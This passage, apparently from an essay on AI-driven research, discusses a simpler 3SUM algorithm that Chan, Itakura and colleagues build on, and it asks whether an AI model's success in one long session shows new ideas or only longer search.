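Every ingredient of this result had been in print for years, so it is a recombination in the same sense as the attack on SIKE. Neither better execution nor recall can explain it, because specialists had looked for such an algorithm for decades without finding one. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, call the result surprising because researchers usually use matrix multiplication as a finished tool and have rarely gained anything by changing its inner workings.

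Chan and colleagues then found a simpler method for 3SUM that computes selected entries of a different kind of product. Its central trick had appeared in a 2010 paper on another subject. They used the method to refute a related hypothesis that the original approach had not refuted. Because other people could quickly build on the idea of computing only what is needed, the model's result is closer to a new principle than its attacks on HAWK and AES are.

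The role of reasoning training is harder to establish. Longer search could explain the result of a single 16-million-token session as well as new ideas could, and Anthropic has not reported how an older model would do on the same task with the same amount of output. One success also does not show how often such sessions fail.
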